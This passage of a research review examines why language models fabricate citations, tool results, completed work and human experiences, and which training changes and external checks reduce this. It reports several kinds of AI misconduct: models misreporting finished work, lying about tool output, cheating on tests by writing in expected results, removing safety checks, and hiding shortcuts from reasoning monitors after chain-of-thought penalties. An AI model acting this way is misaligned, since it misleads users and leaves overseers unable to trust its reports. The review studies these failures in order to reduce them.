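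| Category | What counts | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | Misstating a tool's output or inventing a result that supposedly came from one | 65.0 | 206.8 | 3.2 |
| Calculator hacking | Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to have searched | 11.0 | 35.2 | 3.2 |
| Fabricated facts | Presenting information as true when the chain of thought indicates that it is not | 267.7 | 322.3 | 1.2 |
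| Misrepresenting work completion | Claiming to have finished a task or answered a question without doing so | 256.0 | 259.1 | 1.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Presenting uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete | 244.0 | 246.8 | 1.0 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | Claiming first-hand physical experiences, possessions or contacts | 49.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 |
| Claiming background work | Telling the user that work is going on in the background when it is not | 16.0 | 8.3 | 0.5 |

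These categories only partly match the kinds of fabrication discussed so far. None covers professional licences or separates citations from other facts. An invented reference counts as a fabricated fact only if the model's reasoning shows some awareness that it is false, so the category misses references the model invented without realising they were false.

Even so, a single cause does not easily explain why false claims about tools tripled while misrepresented work and concealed uncertainty hardly changed and claims of real-world experience fell by 30%. Calculator hacking rose as much as false claims about tools, but it began with a specific training fault, so its rise is weak evidence of a general habit.

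The simulation in which GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations helps rule out different user requests as the explanation. In it, GPT-5.4 made false claims about tools at a rate of 198.2 and claimed real-world experiences at a rate of 15.4, so one kind rose and the other fell even though the requests were the same. The simulation was much less accurate for fabricated facts. It predicted that they would fall by more than half, but they rose, so the small increase in the table deserves little weight.

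### How much two releases can show

The rates count fabrications per reply, not per opportunity to fabricate. Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-5.2 dealt with a tool in 10,000 of every 100,000 replies and made a false claim in 65 of them, or 0.65%. If GPT-5.4 dealt with a tool in 31,800 of every 100,000 replies, the same 0.65% would produce about 207 false claims. The count would more than triple even though GPT-5.4 was no less honest about its tools.

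A single dial could therefore still fit the figures if the number of occasions changed enough. In general, the rate of each kind is

rate = occasions × share of occasions on which the model fabricates

If a single cause sets that share for every kind of fabrication, and the occasions for claims of experience stayed the same, the share must have fallen by about 30% to match the drop in those claims. Occasions involving tools would then have to be about 4.5 times as common (3.18 ÷ 0.70) to produce the increase in false claims about tools. That seems a large change for releases a few months apart, but OpenAI has not published how often each model used its tools.

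Measurement problems also make it harder to judge whether these fabrications share a cause. The grader relies on the chain of thought to judge what the model knew, so a model that writes down fewer of its doubts may appear to conceal less. Sheahan and Carroll found that hiding the chain of thought from the grader roughly tripled the error in their estimates of concealed uncertainty, a larger effect than for any other category. OpenAI's registered forecast also gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7 because of a copying error. With the wrong figure, fabricated facts would appear to have quadrupled alongside false claims about tools, and a common cause would have looked much more likely.

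The conversations come only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They exclude business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, OpenAI's coding product and software that other companies build on its models. They therefore leave out much of the work in which an agent might misreport a test result.

OpenAI also adjusts the instructions it gives a model after releasing it. Among the earlier GPT-5 models, the typical category varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, but the largest changes between models exceeded the variation within a deployment. The tripling of false claims about tools is therefore harder to dismiss than the 30% fall in claims of experience. The case against a single cause doesn't depend on that fall, because a single cause should have raised misrepresented work and concealed uncertainty along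 with false claims about tools, and neither rose.

### Later releases and other laboratories

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) also reports that some deceptive behaviours were more common than in GPT-5.4 and others less common. Fabricated facts seemed to increase, but OpenAI suspects that removing personal information from the conversations caused grading errors.

OpenAI compared a simulation using GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, with one using GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), misrepresented work fell by about 30% and concealed uncertainty by 10% with the new model, and calculator hacking did not appear. Fabricated facts were among the categories that appeared to increase, but the grader makes more false accusations in that category. OpenAI tested many categories without adjusting for the number of tests, so some of the smaller changes could be due to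 chance.

The same model also misreported work inside OpenAI. In one case it updated a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it had not. When someone challenged it, it found that its script had assigned the expected answer instead of computing it. So although the rate of misrepresented work was lower in ChatGPT, serious misbehaviour by OpenAI's coding agents increased. OpenAI attributes this increase partly to the model's greater persistence, especially when its instructions emphasise persistence.

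The most recent figures look much more consistent with a single cause, because factual errors and misleading reports about work fell together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations in which users had reported such errors. GPT-5.6 Sol also misrepresented its work in coding tasks four times as often as Astra, and failed to mention that a search tool it needed was unavailable ten times as often. In an updated version of these last two tests, its rates were nearly 8 and 16 times those of GPT-6 Sol, a different model in the new series.

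OpenAI chose these test situations to provoke false claims, so the ratios do not apply to everyday use. The tests also leave out the instructions against deception that OpenAI's products normally include. But the results suggest that factual errors, false reports of work and failures to mention a broken tool can all decrease from one model generation to the next.

The cause of the decrease is unclear because OpenAI changed many things at once. It describes improvements at every stage, from selecting pre-training text to grading in reinforcement learning. One change might have reduced all three problems, or a different change might have reduced each. The comparison also omits invented licences and claims of human experience, and in the March data claims of experience moved in the opposite direction from the others.

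Other laboratories do not appear to have published comparable rates for each kind of fabrication. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four laboratories each reply to 10,000 old public conversations, but they asked the grader only whether a reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in artificial high-stakes scenarios. Both methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order.

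Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may measure a general factor of safety and quality. Such a factor would make different fabrications rise and fall together across models, along with poor refusals and failures to follow instructions. It might reflect how much effort a laboratory puts into post-training overall. A correlation between fabrications would therefore be weak evidence that rewarding persuasive answers causes them.

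### Base models

Naboulsi's base models gave far fewer fabricated answers than the finished versions, so the prediction about base models appears to hold for citations. But most of the increase in fabrication came from training the models to imitate example answers. This is more consistent with models learning the form of a well-supported answer than with a reward for persuasion.

Post-training probably has the opposite effect on claims of human experience. Diep found that assistants with no profession to play acknowledged being AIs in almost every answer about their own expertise. A base model would not be especially likely to do this, because people wrote most of the text in which someone explains how they learned their trade. Post-training therefore seems to make one kind of fabrication more common and another rarer. Researchers could test this directly by asking base models and assistants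 the same questions about their experience, using the same transcript format.

### Steering a model towards fabrication

If fabrications have a common cause, they might also have a common representation inside the model. Persona vectors, a technique from Anthropic researchers in 2025, offer one way to look for it. While a model processes text, each layer represents its current state as a long list of numbers. Researchers compare the average state when the model shows a trait with the average when it does not. The difference is a direction, v, which they can add to the model's state, h, as it writes:

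h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers can extract such a direction automatically from a written description of the trait and use it to raise or suppress sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or hallucination.

*Steering at the Source* (2026), which uses the same kind of vector, defines hallucination as trying to "fabricate facts or details in order to appear more knowledgeable, confident, or authoritative". This definition already includes the motive that a test of the single-cause hypothesis would have to establish. A vector based on it may show that a model can represent bluffing, but not that ordinary invented references come from bluffing. The definition also covers every invented fact or detail, so a score based on it does not show whether fabrication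 of citations, credentials and tool results rises and falls together.

Controlling a behaviour with one direction doesn't identify its cause either. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), researchers reduced sycophancy using directions for general roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, rather than directions extracted from examples of sycophancy. In a Gemma model, the best roles had 68% of the effect of a direction made specifically for sycophancy, and in a Qwen model they had 98%, even though the general and specific directions pointed in quite different ways. A direction that suppresses fabrication could likewise be one of several ways to make a model more careful. The study did not test whether the role directions affect other misbehaviour.

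Researchers could test for a shared cause by extracting a direction in the model's activations from invented references alone, then suppressing it and measuring how often the model invents references, licence numbers and tool results. If all three became less common without the model refusing ordinary requests, a shared mechanism would be much more likely.

### Whether reward hacking spreads to other dishonesty

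Researchers can look for a common cause more directly by training a model to cheat at one task and then testing it on another. Transluce suggested that reward hacking might have contributed to o3's false claims about running code. A model that is repeatedly rewarded for exploiting weak grading might learn a general habit of giving answers that only look right.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested this with two OpenAI models. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that cheated on the tests, for example by skipping them or writing in the expected results, and compared it with a copy trained on answers that did not cheat. The second model, from the o3-mini family, learned to cheat on its own during reinforcement learning because its grader did not detect changes to the tests. By the end it cheated about 80% of the time,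 while a copy trained on the same kind of tasks with a stricter grader almost never did.

None of the models gave malicious answers in the main test, which asked questions such as what they would do as ruler of the world. The researchers then looked for subtler effects:

- **Tool deception:** the model receives a question that it cannot answer without a tool it does not have. The test measures whether it confidently gives an answer anyway.
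- **Impossible facts:** the model receives a question about an event after the end of its training data.
- **Oversight sabotage:** the model can improve its performance on a task by removing a safety check.

Learning to cheat made GPT-4o worse on tool deception, sabotage and impossible facts. It made o3-mini worse on tool deception and sabotage, but not on impossible facts. Tool deception increased as o3-mini learned to cheat, and decreased in the copy with the stricter grader.

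The o3-mini comparison is the best evidence so far that lax grading in one area can increase dishonesty in another. It trained two copies of the same model on the same kind of tasks with different graders. In GPT-4o, imitating bad examples was enough to produce this effect without any reward.

These experiments do not quite measure fabricated signals. A model that confidently names today's temperature fails the tool deception test even if its answer doesn't mention checking a weather service. The impossible-facts test measures invented answers, not any sources attached to them. Neither test included citations or credentials. The experiments also rewarded cheating to pass programming tests, which is different from rewarding a model for seeming helpful or persuasive.

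Wang and colleagues also searched GPT-4o for internal features connected with these behaviours. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's activity into many features people can often interpret. One feature was most active on text about one character deceiving another. Strengthening it increased sabotage, tool deception and invented answers about impossible facts. One internal change can therefore affect more than one kind of false answer.

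Another feature, which the researchers call the "toxic persona", increased invented facts and sabotage but not tool deception. It was also the main feature behind the openly malicious behaviour that GPT-4o showed after they trained it on bad advice. In a related experiment, models from the o3-mini family that were rewarded for bad advice sometimes referred to themselves in their reasoning as characters such as "AntiGPT". Reward can therefore act partly by changing the role a model plays, so the reward and role accounts overlap. But this particular role doesn't explain every kind of fabrication, because the toxic persona feature didn't increase tool deception.

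Other work finds that dishonesty can spread after very little bad training data. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that models became more dishonest when as little as 1% of a training set was misaligned examples, and when a small proportion of the users giving feedback were biased. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports similar effects from wrong answers in mathematics, programming and medicine, including subtle errors. The first study tested lying under pressure and strategic deception. These behaviours are quite different from inventing a reference, which a model may do without any sign that it knows the reference is false.

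Training that rewards apparent helpfulness may spread less easily, since the unverified claims that Liang and colleagues measured rose much less outside the shop.

### One cause, separate causes or a shared weakness

A single cause would explain why several problems declined together in GPT-6 Astra, and why learning to cheat at programming can make a model more willing to answer without a necessary tool. It doesn't easily explain why false claims about tools tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 while misrepresented work stayed the same. It also doesn't explain why o1 seemed to knowingly invent references less often than o1-preview, but misreported its own procedure more often. The leading assistants also declined to claim medical licences in Spotlight PA's test, though some of the models behind them readily invent references.

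These differences, and the fact that some changes affect mainly one kind of fabrication, suggest partly separate causes. A search tool makes nonexistent references rarer, a harness that waits for results prevents an agent from writing them in advance, and removing a professional persona largely stops a model from claiming a false career. But the causes probably have something in common, because cheating on programming tests also affects answers to questions about missing tools, and strengthening one feature increases both invented facts and tool deception.

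A third possibility is that these fabrications share a weakness but each kind has a different trigger. In most of these cases, the model lacks something it needs for an answer and continues without checking or admitting the gap. The trigger might be a request for more references than the model remembers, or a tool that reports success but returns nothing. Training would leave the weakness in place if graders seldom rewarded the model for checking or admitting the gap. Each kind of fabrication could then become more or less frequent with its own trigger, and all of them could decline when developers corrected the weakness.

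Unlike the single-cause hypothesis, in which a model learns to fabricate because false signals earn a bonus, this explanation requires no bonus. The shared weakness can persist as long as graders rarely check for fabrications or hardly penalise the ones they find. The right-or-wrong grading that Kalai and colleagues describe is one example. Under such grading, text prediction supplies the invented detail and training does little to remove it.

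The evidence moderately favours a shared weakness as the cause of fabricated references and tool results. It counts fairly strongly against the idea that a single factor raising or lowering all fabrication could alone explain them, though reward may still strengthen particular habits, as it did with calculator hacking. A shared weakness explains professional personas less well, because a model playing a neurosurgeon seems to be following a request to stay in character rather than making up for missing information.

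The idea of a shared weakness is appealing partly because it can explain almost any result. If two kinds of fabrication become less common together, someone can say that developers reduced the weakness, and if only one does, that its trigger changed. To be more useful than the other explanations, the idea has to predict results in advance. For example, if the weakness is shared, rewarding a model for admitting failed tool calls should also make it invent fewer references, even if it gets no practice with references and no more information about them. If the training improved only its reports about tools, separate causes would be more likely. Researchers could also test requests for licence numbers, which none of the steering or transfer experiments described here measured.

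## Which changes to training reduce fabrication?

If training leaves a model willing to make up missing information, or rewards it for doing so convincingly, changing the rewards should reduce fabrication. Researchers have mostly tested this on wrong answers to factual questions, which are easy to score, and far less on invented references and tool results.

### Paying for "I don't know"

The case for rewarding models when they decline to answer assumes that they fabricate by filling gaps in their knowledge with plausible text, and that grading answers only as right or wrong never makes declining worthwhile. It also assumes that a model can tell, at least roughly, when it lacks knowledge.

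Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, used this reward:

- 1 for a correct answer
- r for "I don't know"
- −1 for a wrong answer

Suppose a model is rewarded 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and r for saying "I don't know". If it has probability p of being right, the expected reward for answering is 2p − 1, so it should answer only if p is above (1 + r)/2. Jha and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and IBM's Granite 3.3 2B, with several values of r. The questions came from medical entrance exams and had four options plus "I don't know".

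| Reward r | Confidence needed to answer | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained | Granite: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 65.4% / 27.3% / 7.3% | 44.8% / 48.6% / 6.6% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7.0% |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7% / 27.0% / 16.0% | 15.0% / 6.0% / 78.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% / 10.3% / 41.0% | 0% / 0% / 100% |

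Neither model abstained when the reward for abstaining, r, was −0.5. A blind guess among four options also earns −0.5 on average, so abstaining could never do better than guessing.

With r at 0.3, Qwen's wrong answers fell by 17.0 percentage points, but its right answers fell by 17.4, even though Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate values of r reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy. The trained model is therefore no better than the original if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, but it is much better if a wrong answer does three times as much harm. With r at 0, Qwen's right answers fell by almost ten points and its wrong answers stayed about the same. The test had only about 100 questions, so the smaller differences mean little.

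With a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, Granite abstained on every question. That is useless to a user but a reasonable response to the reward, since Granite's answers before training would have earned slightly less than zero on average.

The method did not work on open-ended maths problems because Granite almost never abstained on them before training, so reinforcement learning had hardly any abstention to strengthen. The researchers got around this by first training the model to imitate answers, a random 30% of which they had replaced with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, its wrong answers had fallen from 54% to 26% and its right answers from 46% to 35%.

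*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, had better results. It trained copies of the same model on the same questions with different scoring rules, a direct test that the grading argument had lacked. One rule gave −1 for both errors and abstentions, and the other gave 0 for abstentions. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, when the model was given retrieved documents.

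| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 for errors and abstentions | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −1 for errors, 0 for abstentions | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

A rule that scores abstentions as errors trains a model to guess, as Kalai and colleagues had argued from the arithmetic of scoring. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, this rule gives them all the same score, and the model learns nothing from that group. A rule that scores abstentions higher than errors puts them above the average, so GRPO reinforces them.

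The share of correct answers also fell, by 3.7 percentage points on CRAG compared with the harsher rule and by 7.8 points on average across four sets of questions. Raising the reward for abstention to 0.5 reduced wrong answers further, to 15.8%, but lowered the share of correct answers by another 6 points.

### How a penalty can silence a model

*KARL* (2026) reports that fixed rewards of this kind can cause a rapid rise in abstention early in training, from which the model does not recover. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens.

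Let a be the probability that the model answers a question instead of abstaining. In this analysis, the reward pushes a up or down with a force proportional to a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when a is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when a is 0.001. If the penalty for errors is large enough that the model loses points on average by answering everything, training lowers a. Because the same parameters affect every question, a falls even for questions that the model can answer. Soon the model answers so rarely that it almost never earns points on those questions.

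The same factor also multiplies the KL penalty, a term developers usually add to pull a model back towards its earlier behaviour. That pull therefore fades as well, though many would expect it to prevent the problem.

Che and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-1.5B with trivia questions. On 500 questions the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control, they removed the reward signal from the questions the model was bad at, and the median stayed at 1.000. A 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed and took more than 6,000 steps to recover. During a collapse the average reward rises towards zero, so a developer who watches only that figure sees an improvement.

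GRPO can also cancel the effect of the penalty size that the developer chose, because it divides each score by the spread of scores in its group. In a group with one wrong answer and seven abstentions, the wrong answer scores about −2.65 whether the penalty was 1 or 9, and a right answer in its place would score +2.65. When answers are this rare, the model learns to answer if it is at least 50% sure, although a penalty of 9 should teach it to wait until it is at least 90% sure.

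*TruthRL* probably avoided the collapse because its penalty was only 1 and answering did not lose points on average in its training data. The results for the two smaller models fit this explanation. Before training, Granite gave more wrong answers than right ones and Qwen did not, and only Granite drifted into mass refusal when r was 0.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) proposes giving search agents a larger reward for abstaining on questions they are less likely to answer correctly. The reward for abstaining is 1 − p, where p is the agent's estimated chance of answering that question correctly, and it shrinks if the agent abstains too often.

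### Paying for accurate confidence

Che and colleagues prefer to remove abstention from training altogether. The model must always answer and report its confidence, and the developer decides later how much confidence an answer needs before a user sees it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), from MIT, trains models with a reward of this type, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes out as

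R = a − (q − a)²

where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The model therefore does best by reporting q = p, and it also gains by raising p. With p = 0.6, an honest report earns 0.36 on average, while a claim to be certain earns 0.20.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. Without the first, a model with a 30% chance of being right would lose 0.21 on average by reporting 30% confidence, but nothing by giving a deliberately wrong answer and reporting zero confidence.

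*Beyond Binary Rewards* reports much better calibration with little effect on accuracy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. Che and colleagues gave correctness twice the weight of the confidence term. In their smaller model, the share of questions it was confident enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. However, they read confidence from the model's internal state rather than its words, so the experiment does not show that the model would tell a user how sure it was.

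None of these experiments counted invented references or licences, false tool reports, or false claims of experience. Rewarding a model for admitting uncertainty is most promising for references, because a model often has some information about whether a title is real. It is poorly suited to a model playing a doctor, because the model claims a licence as part of its role and the reward gives it no clear reason to stop.

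### Confessions

A model can also learn to report its own faults. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its answer. In it, the model lists what the instructions required, assesses whether the answer complied, and mentions anything doubtful. This method assumes that the model has information about its faults and that the reward for the answer encourages it to omit them, so it belongs with the reward-based explanation of fabrication.

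A grader scores the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession changes the answer's score. If the two shared one score, and a made-up test report added 0.2 to it while admitting the invention subtracted 0.5, training would favour models that invented the report and then denied it. With separate scores, a model that has invented a report loses nothing by admitting it and earns the reward for honesty.

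This still depends on the confession's grader, which may lack information about whether the tests ran. Joglekar and colleagues assume that telling the truth is usually the easiest way to score well, since a lying model has to invent a cover story and keep it consistent. They think this assumption is best supported for flagrant misbehaviour.

In tests designed to provoke faults, the model admitted them about three quarters of the time on average. In about 4% of responses, it misbehaved and did not admit it. Training made its confessions only modestly more honest, so the model must already have been able to admit many of its faults.

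The tests covered hallucination, disobeyed instructions, reward hacking and scheming. Of the four kinds of fabricated signal, these categories overlap with invented references and false reports of work, but not with false claims to licences or human experience. A confession leaves the fabrication in the answer, so it helps only if a person or a program reads it and acts on it. It also cannot expose an invented reference that the model misidentifies as real.

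### Graders that check the evidence

If models fabricate because training rewards it, a more direct remedy is to have the grader look up the evidence. If the grader opened every cited source, a model would gain nothing by inventing one.

The closest published experiment checks facts rather than citations. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) collected up to ten web pages for each training question. When the model answered, a search program picked the most relevant passages, and a second model looked for contradictions between them and the answer. The reward was 0 if the second model found any contradiction and 1 otherwise.

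Training reduced Qwen3-8B's share of wrong claims in long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%. In short biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones barely changed (from 8.8 to 8.6). The model had mostly stopped adding details it was unsure of. On PopQA, a set of questions about less famous subjects, it learned to abstain 55.2% of the time. It answered slightly fewer short questions correctly, but when the researchers made it guess, it was as accurate as before.

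Chen and colleagues also found that a model could game such rewards. When training did too little to keep it close to the original model, it wrote very short, uninformative answers that contained nothing to contradict. When the reward was instead based on the percentage of claims that the web pages supported, it added irrelevant truths or wrote in generalities. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, then dropped from 54.7% to 42.2%, compared with 53.9% under the all-or-nothing reward.

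This grader might miss an invented reference, because it penalises contradictions and web pages rarely state that a particular paper does not exist. A grader for citations would have to accept a citation only after finding the source, opening it and checking that it supports the sentence. It would also need to avoid penalising real sources that are obscure or behind a paywall, or the model would learn to cite only what is easy to find.

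The harness already has the evidence needed to check claims about tool results. A grader could take each claim, such as "all tests passed", look for a matching command in the log and compare the claim with the recorded output. Gurram's strict program did much of this when it marked finished agents. To catch calculator hacking, the grader would also have to compare what the model typed into the browser with what the answer implied.

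Nobody appears to have published a training experiment that penalised a model for citations that failed to open or for claims that its tool log contradicted. The nearest result is the o3-mini comparison by Wang and colleagues, in which a stricter grader for programming tasks made the model less likely to answer confidently when it lacked a necessary tool. A grader could also look up licence numbers in a public register, or penalise claims of a human career unless the user wanted fiction, but there seem to be no published results for either.

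Developers would also have to switch the tools off for some of this training. Otherwise the model may keep citing sources when it cannot search, as *ResearchMath-14K* suggested newer models do.

### Correcting the reward model

Opening every source is slow, so developers will probably keep using reward models that score an answer from its text alone. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on scores from one such model, a general quality judge, the rate of wrong claims in long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%, although errors on short questions fell slightly. In one example, the judge's score depended more on detail than on accuracy, and correcting a factual error raised it by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

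A developer could estimate how much a reward model favours citations regardless of their quality and subtract that amount. If s is the original score, n the number of citations and k the estimated bonus for each, the corrected score is s − kn. This removes the reward for real citations as well as invented ones, so the model may stop citing. In the votes from Search Arena, irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones, and a correction based on the number of citations cannot distinguish between them. To keep an incentive for real sources, the developer could add a bonus g for each of the v citations that someone has verified, giving s − kn + gv. Someone would again have to check citations, though checking a sample might be enough.

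The same correction could apply to confident wording, which is also easy to measure. Training would then no longer favor confident wording, but the model might hedge even where its answers are reliable.

Correcting the reward model in this way helps only to the extent that models fabricate because the signals earn a bonus. If most fabricated citations instead come from learning to imitate well-supported answers, as Naboulsi's results suggest, it will remove only part of the problem. No one appears to have trained a model on such a corrected score and then counted any of the four kinds of fabrication. The one similar production case is not encouraging, because calculator hacking persisted in later models after OpenAI had identified the faulty reward behind it.

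### The danger of penalising the reasoning

Some fabrications are much easier to detect in a model's reasoning than in its answer. For example, o1-preview's reasoning included a plan to format plausible links. A grader that penalised such passages would catch fabrications that readers could not detect from the answer alone.

Google did something similar by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the run was small and did not contribute to any released model. During it, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2%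 to 36.4%.

Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, the ones the model didn't mention became about four times as frequent (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2), while those it mentioned became only about 10% less frequent. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the drop in how often shortcuts were mentioned.

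A model can avoid such a penalty and keep the shortcut's reward by taking the shortcut without mentioning it in its reasoning. Giving up the shortcut also avoids the penalty, but the model then loses the reward. Google gives the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Anthropic has made the same mistake more than once, and Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that this mistake can make deliberate misbehaviour look unintentional.

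Google's figures are about shortcuts, and no comparable experiment appears to exist for invented references, tool results, licences or experiences, but the incentive would be the same. Penalising o1-preview's remark about plausible links could remove the remark without removing the made-up links. It would also undermine measurements that rely on the reasoning, such as OpenAI's rate of fabricated facts, which would fall even if the model invented as much as before.

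## Which checks outside the model prevent or expose fabrication?

Software that checks a finished answer does not reward or penalise the model, so it cannot teach the model to hide anything. It also works whatever the cause of the fabrication, because an invented paper will be missing from a database in any case. The software needs a reliable record to compare the answer with. Bibliographic databases list most published papers, a harness can log every tool call, and public registers list doctors' licences. However, nobody keeps a record of the experiences that a chatbot character claims.

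### Looking up references

A citation checker works in four steps:

1. It splits the reference into authors, title, journal, year and DOI.
2. It searches one or more bibliographic databases for the title or DOI.
3. It compares the best match with the reference, field by field.
4. It accepts the reference, reports a mismatch or flags the reference as not found.

*CheckIfExist* (2026) describes a free tool that queries the databases Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and returns a result within seconds. The system in *CiteAudit* (2026) also searches the web and reuses its records of references it has already verified.

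The comparison step can reject real papers or accept invented ones. The audit in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* gave up to 60 points for the title, depending on how many words the cited title shared with the database title, and up to 20 each for the authors and the year. Suppose a model invents a paper called "Deep learning for crack detection in concrete bridges", and the closest database entry is "Deep learning for crack detection in concrete pavements", with the same year but different authors. Seven of the nine distinct words appear in both titles, which gives 47 points, and the year adds 20. The total of 67 passes the lenient threshold of 65. A real title with the right year and entirely made-up authors gets 80 points, which passes even the strict threshold.

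Models do produce references of that kind. *Testing Our Foundations* found 17 that combined a real title with wrong details, and all 17 had at least some invented authors. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a checker that catches fakes mainly from their author lists. The checker flagged 94 of the 100 faulty citations from NeurIPS 2025 and missed only fabrications that resembled a single real paper in both title and authors. The test included no genuine citations, so it does not show how often the checker would wrongly flag real ones.

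False alarms are the larger problem. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) verified 104 references from three documents by hand and then ran five checkers on them.

| Checker | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Real references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
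| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

About a third of these references were faulty, far more than in most papers. On arXiv, an estimated 0.4% of references in 2025 were hallucinated, or about 4 in 1,000. At the rates in the table, RefChecker would catch nearly all 4 and wrongly flag about 505 of the other 996. Three documents are too few for a precise estimate, but the false alarm rate would have to fall more than a hundredfold before most flags were correct.

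Badalova and Mayr blame errors in reading PDFs, sensitivity to formatting and gaps in the databases. Larger studies have the same difficulty. When Zhao and colleagues searched their main databases, 4.9% of references had no match. After they removed text that was probably not an academic reference, the figure was 2.33%, still about six times the share of arXiv references they estimate models invented. They then searched Google Scholar for the references that were still unmatched.

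A flag therefore gives a person reason to look but doesn't prove fabrication. This matters more as penalties grow. *Testing Our Foundations* reports that arXiv has proposed lengthy bans for authors who submit fabricated references, and that some conferences reject such papers without review. Checking can still find what reviewers miss. Badalova and Mayr report that final checks at ACL 2026, a language-processing conference, found citations to nonexistent literature in more than 100 accepted papers.

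### Copying the reference from a database

Authors can avoid many errors by letting ordinary software fill in the details of each reference. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search, for references to 931 real papers. The models got 83.6% of the individual details right, but only 50.9% of the references were entirely correct.

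The researchers then used a program called clibib, which takes an identifier such as a DOI and returns the publisher's record. This worked best when the model first wrote its reference as usual. The program then fetched the record and checked that the two titles were similar enough, and the model replaced its own details with those in the record. This raised the share of entirely correct references to 78.3%, and only 0.8% of the details that had been right became wrong. When GPT-5 and Claude could call clibib themselves while searching, 4.8% of correct details became wrong, and 11.1% of lookups found nothing.

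The test favoured the program in two ways. The program looked papers up using the benchmark's own records, so it did not have to work out which paper the user meant, and the researchers had built much of the answer key with clibib. The experiment shows that software can correct the details of a known paper. A failed lookup would also be a useful warning that a paper may be invented, but the experiment does not show how well the method exposes such papers.

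### Signs that need no database

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* also tested ways to spot doubtful references with less work. When only one of its ten models gave a title, that title matched a real publication 16.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% when at least three models gave it. Filtering by agreement requires several models and discards real but obscure papers that only one of them cites.

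A second method, a classifier, used only the text of the reference. References labelled as hallucinated tended to have fewer authors, and 5% of them contained "et al.", compared with 22% of verified ones. Given one reference of each kind, the classifier identified the hallucinated one 87.6% of the time. On references from a model absent from its training data, its success rate ranged from 67.2% for Kimi K2.5 to 91.6% for GPT-4o-mini. But many of the references labelled as hallucinated were probably real, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise untidy references.

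None of these methods detects a real paper cited for something it does not say. A checker would have to open the source, find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim. All five tools in the comparison check only that the source exists and that its details are right.

### Keeping the model from writing the tool's result

The harness can prevent some fabricated tool results, for example with a stop sequence, a string of characters at which the harness stops the model from writing further. Hugging Face's lesson uses the word "Observation". This works only if the model writes that exact word. A model that wrote "Result" instead would continue and invent the tool's output.

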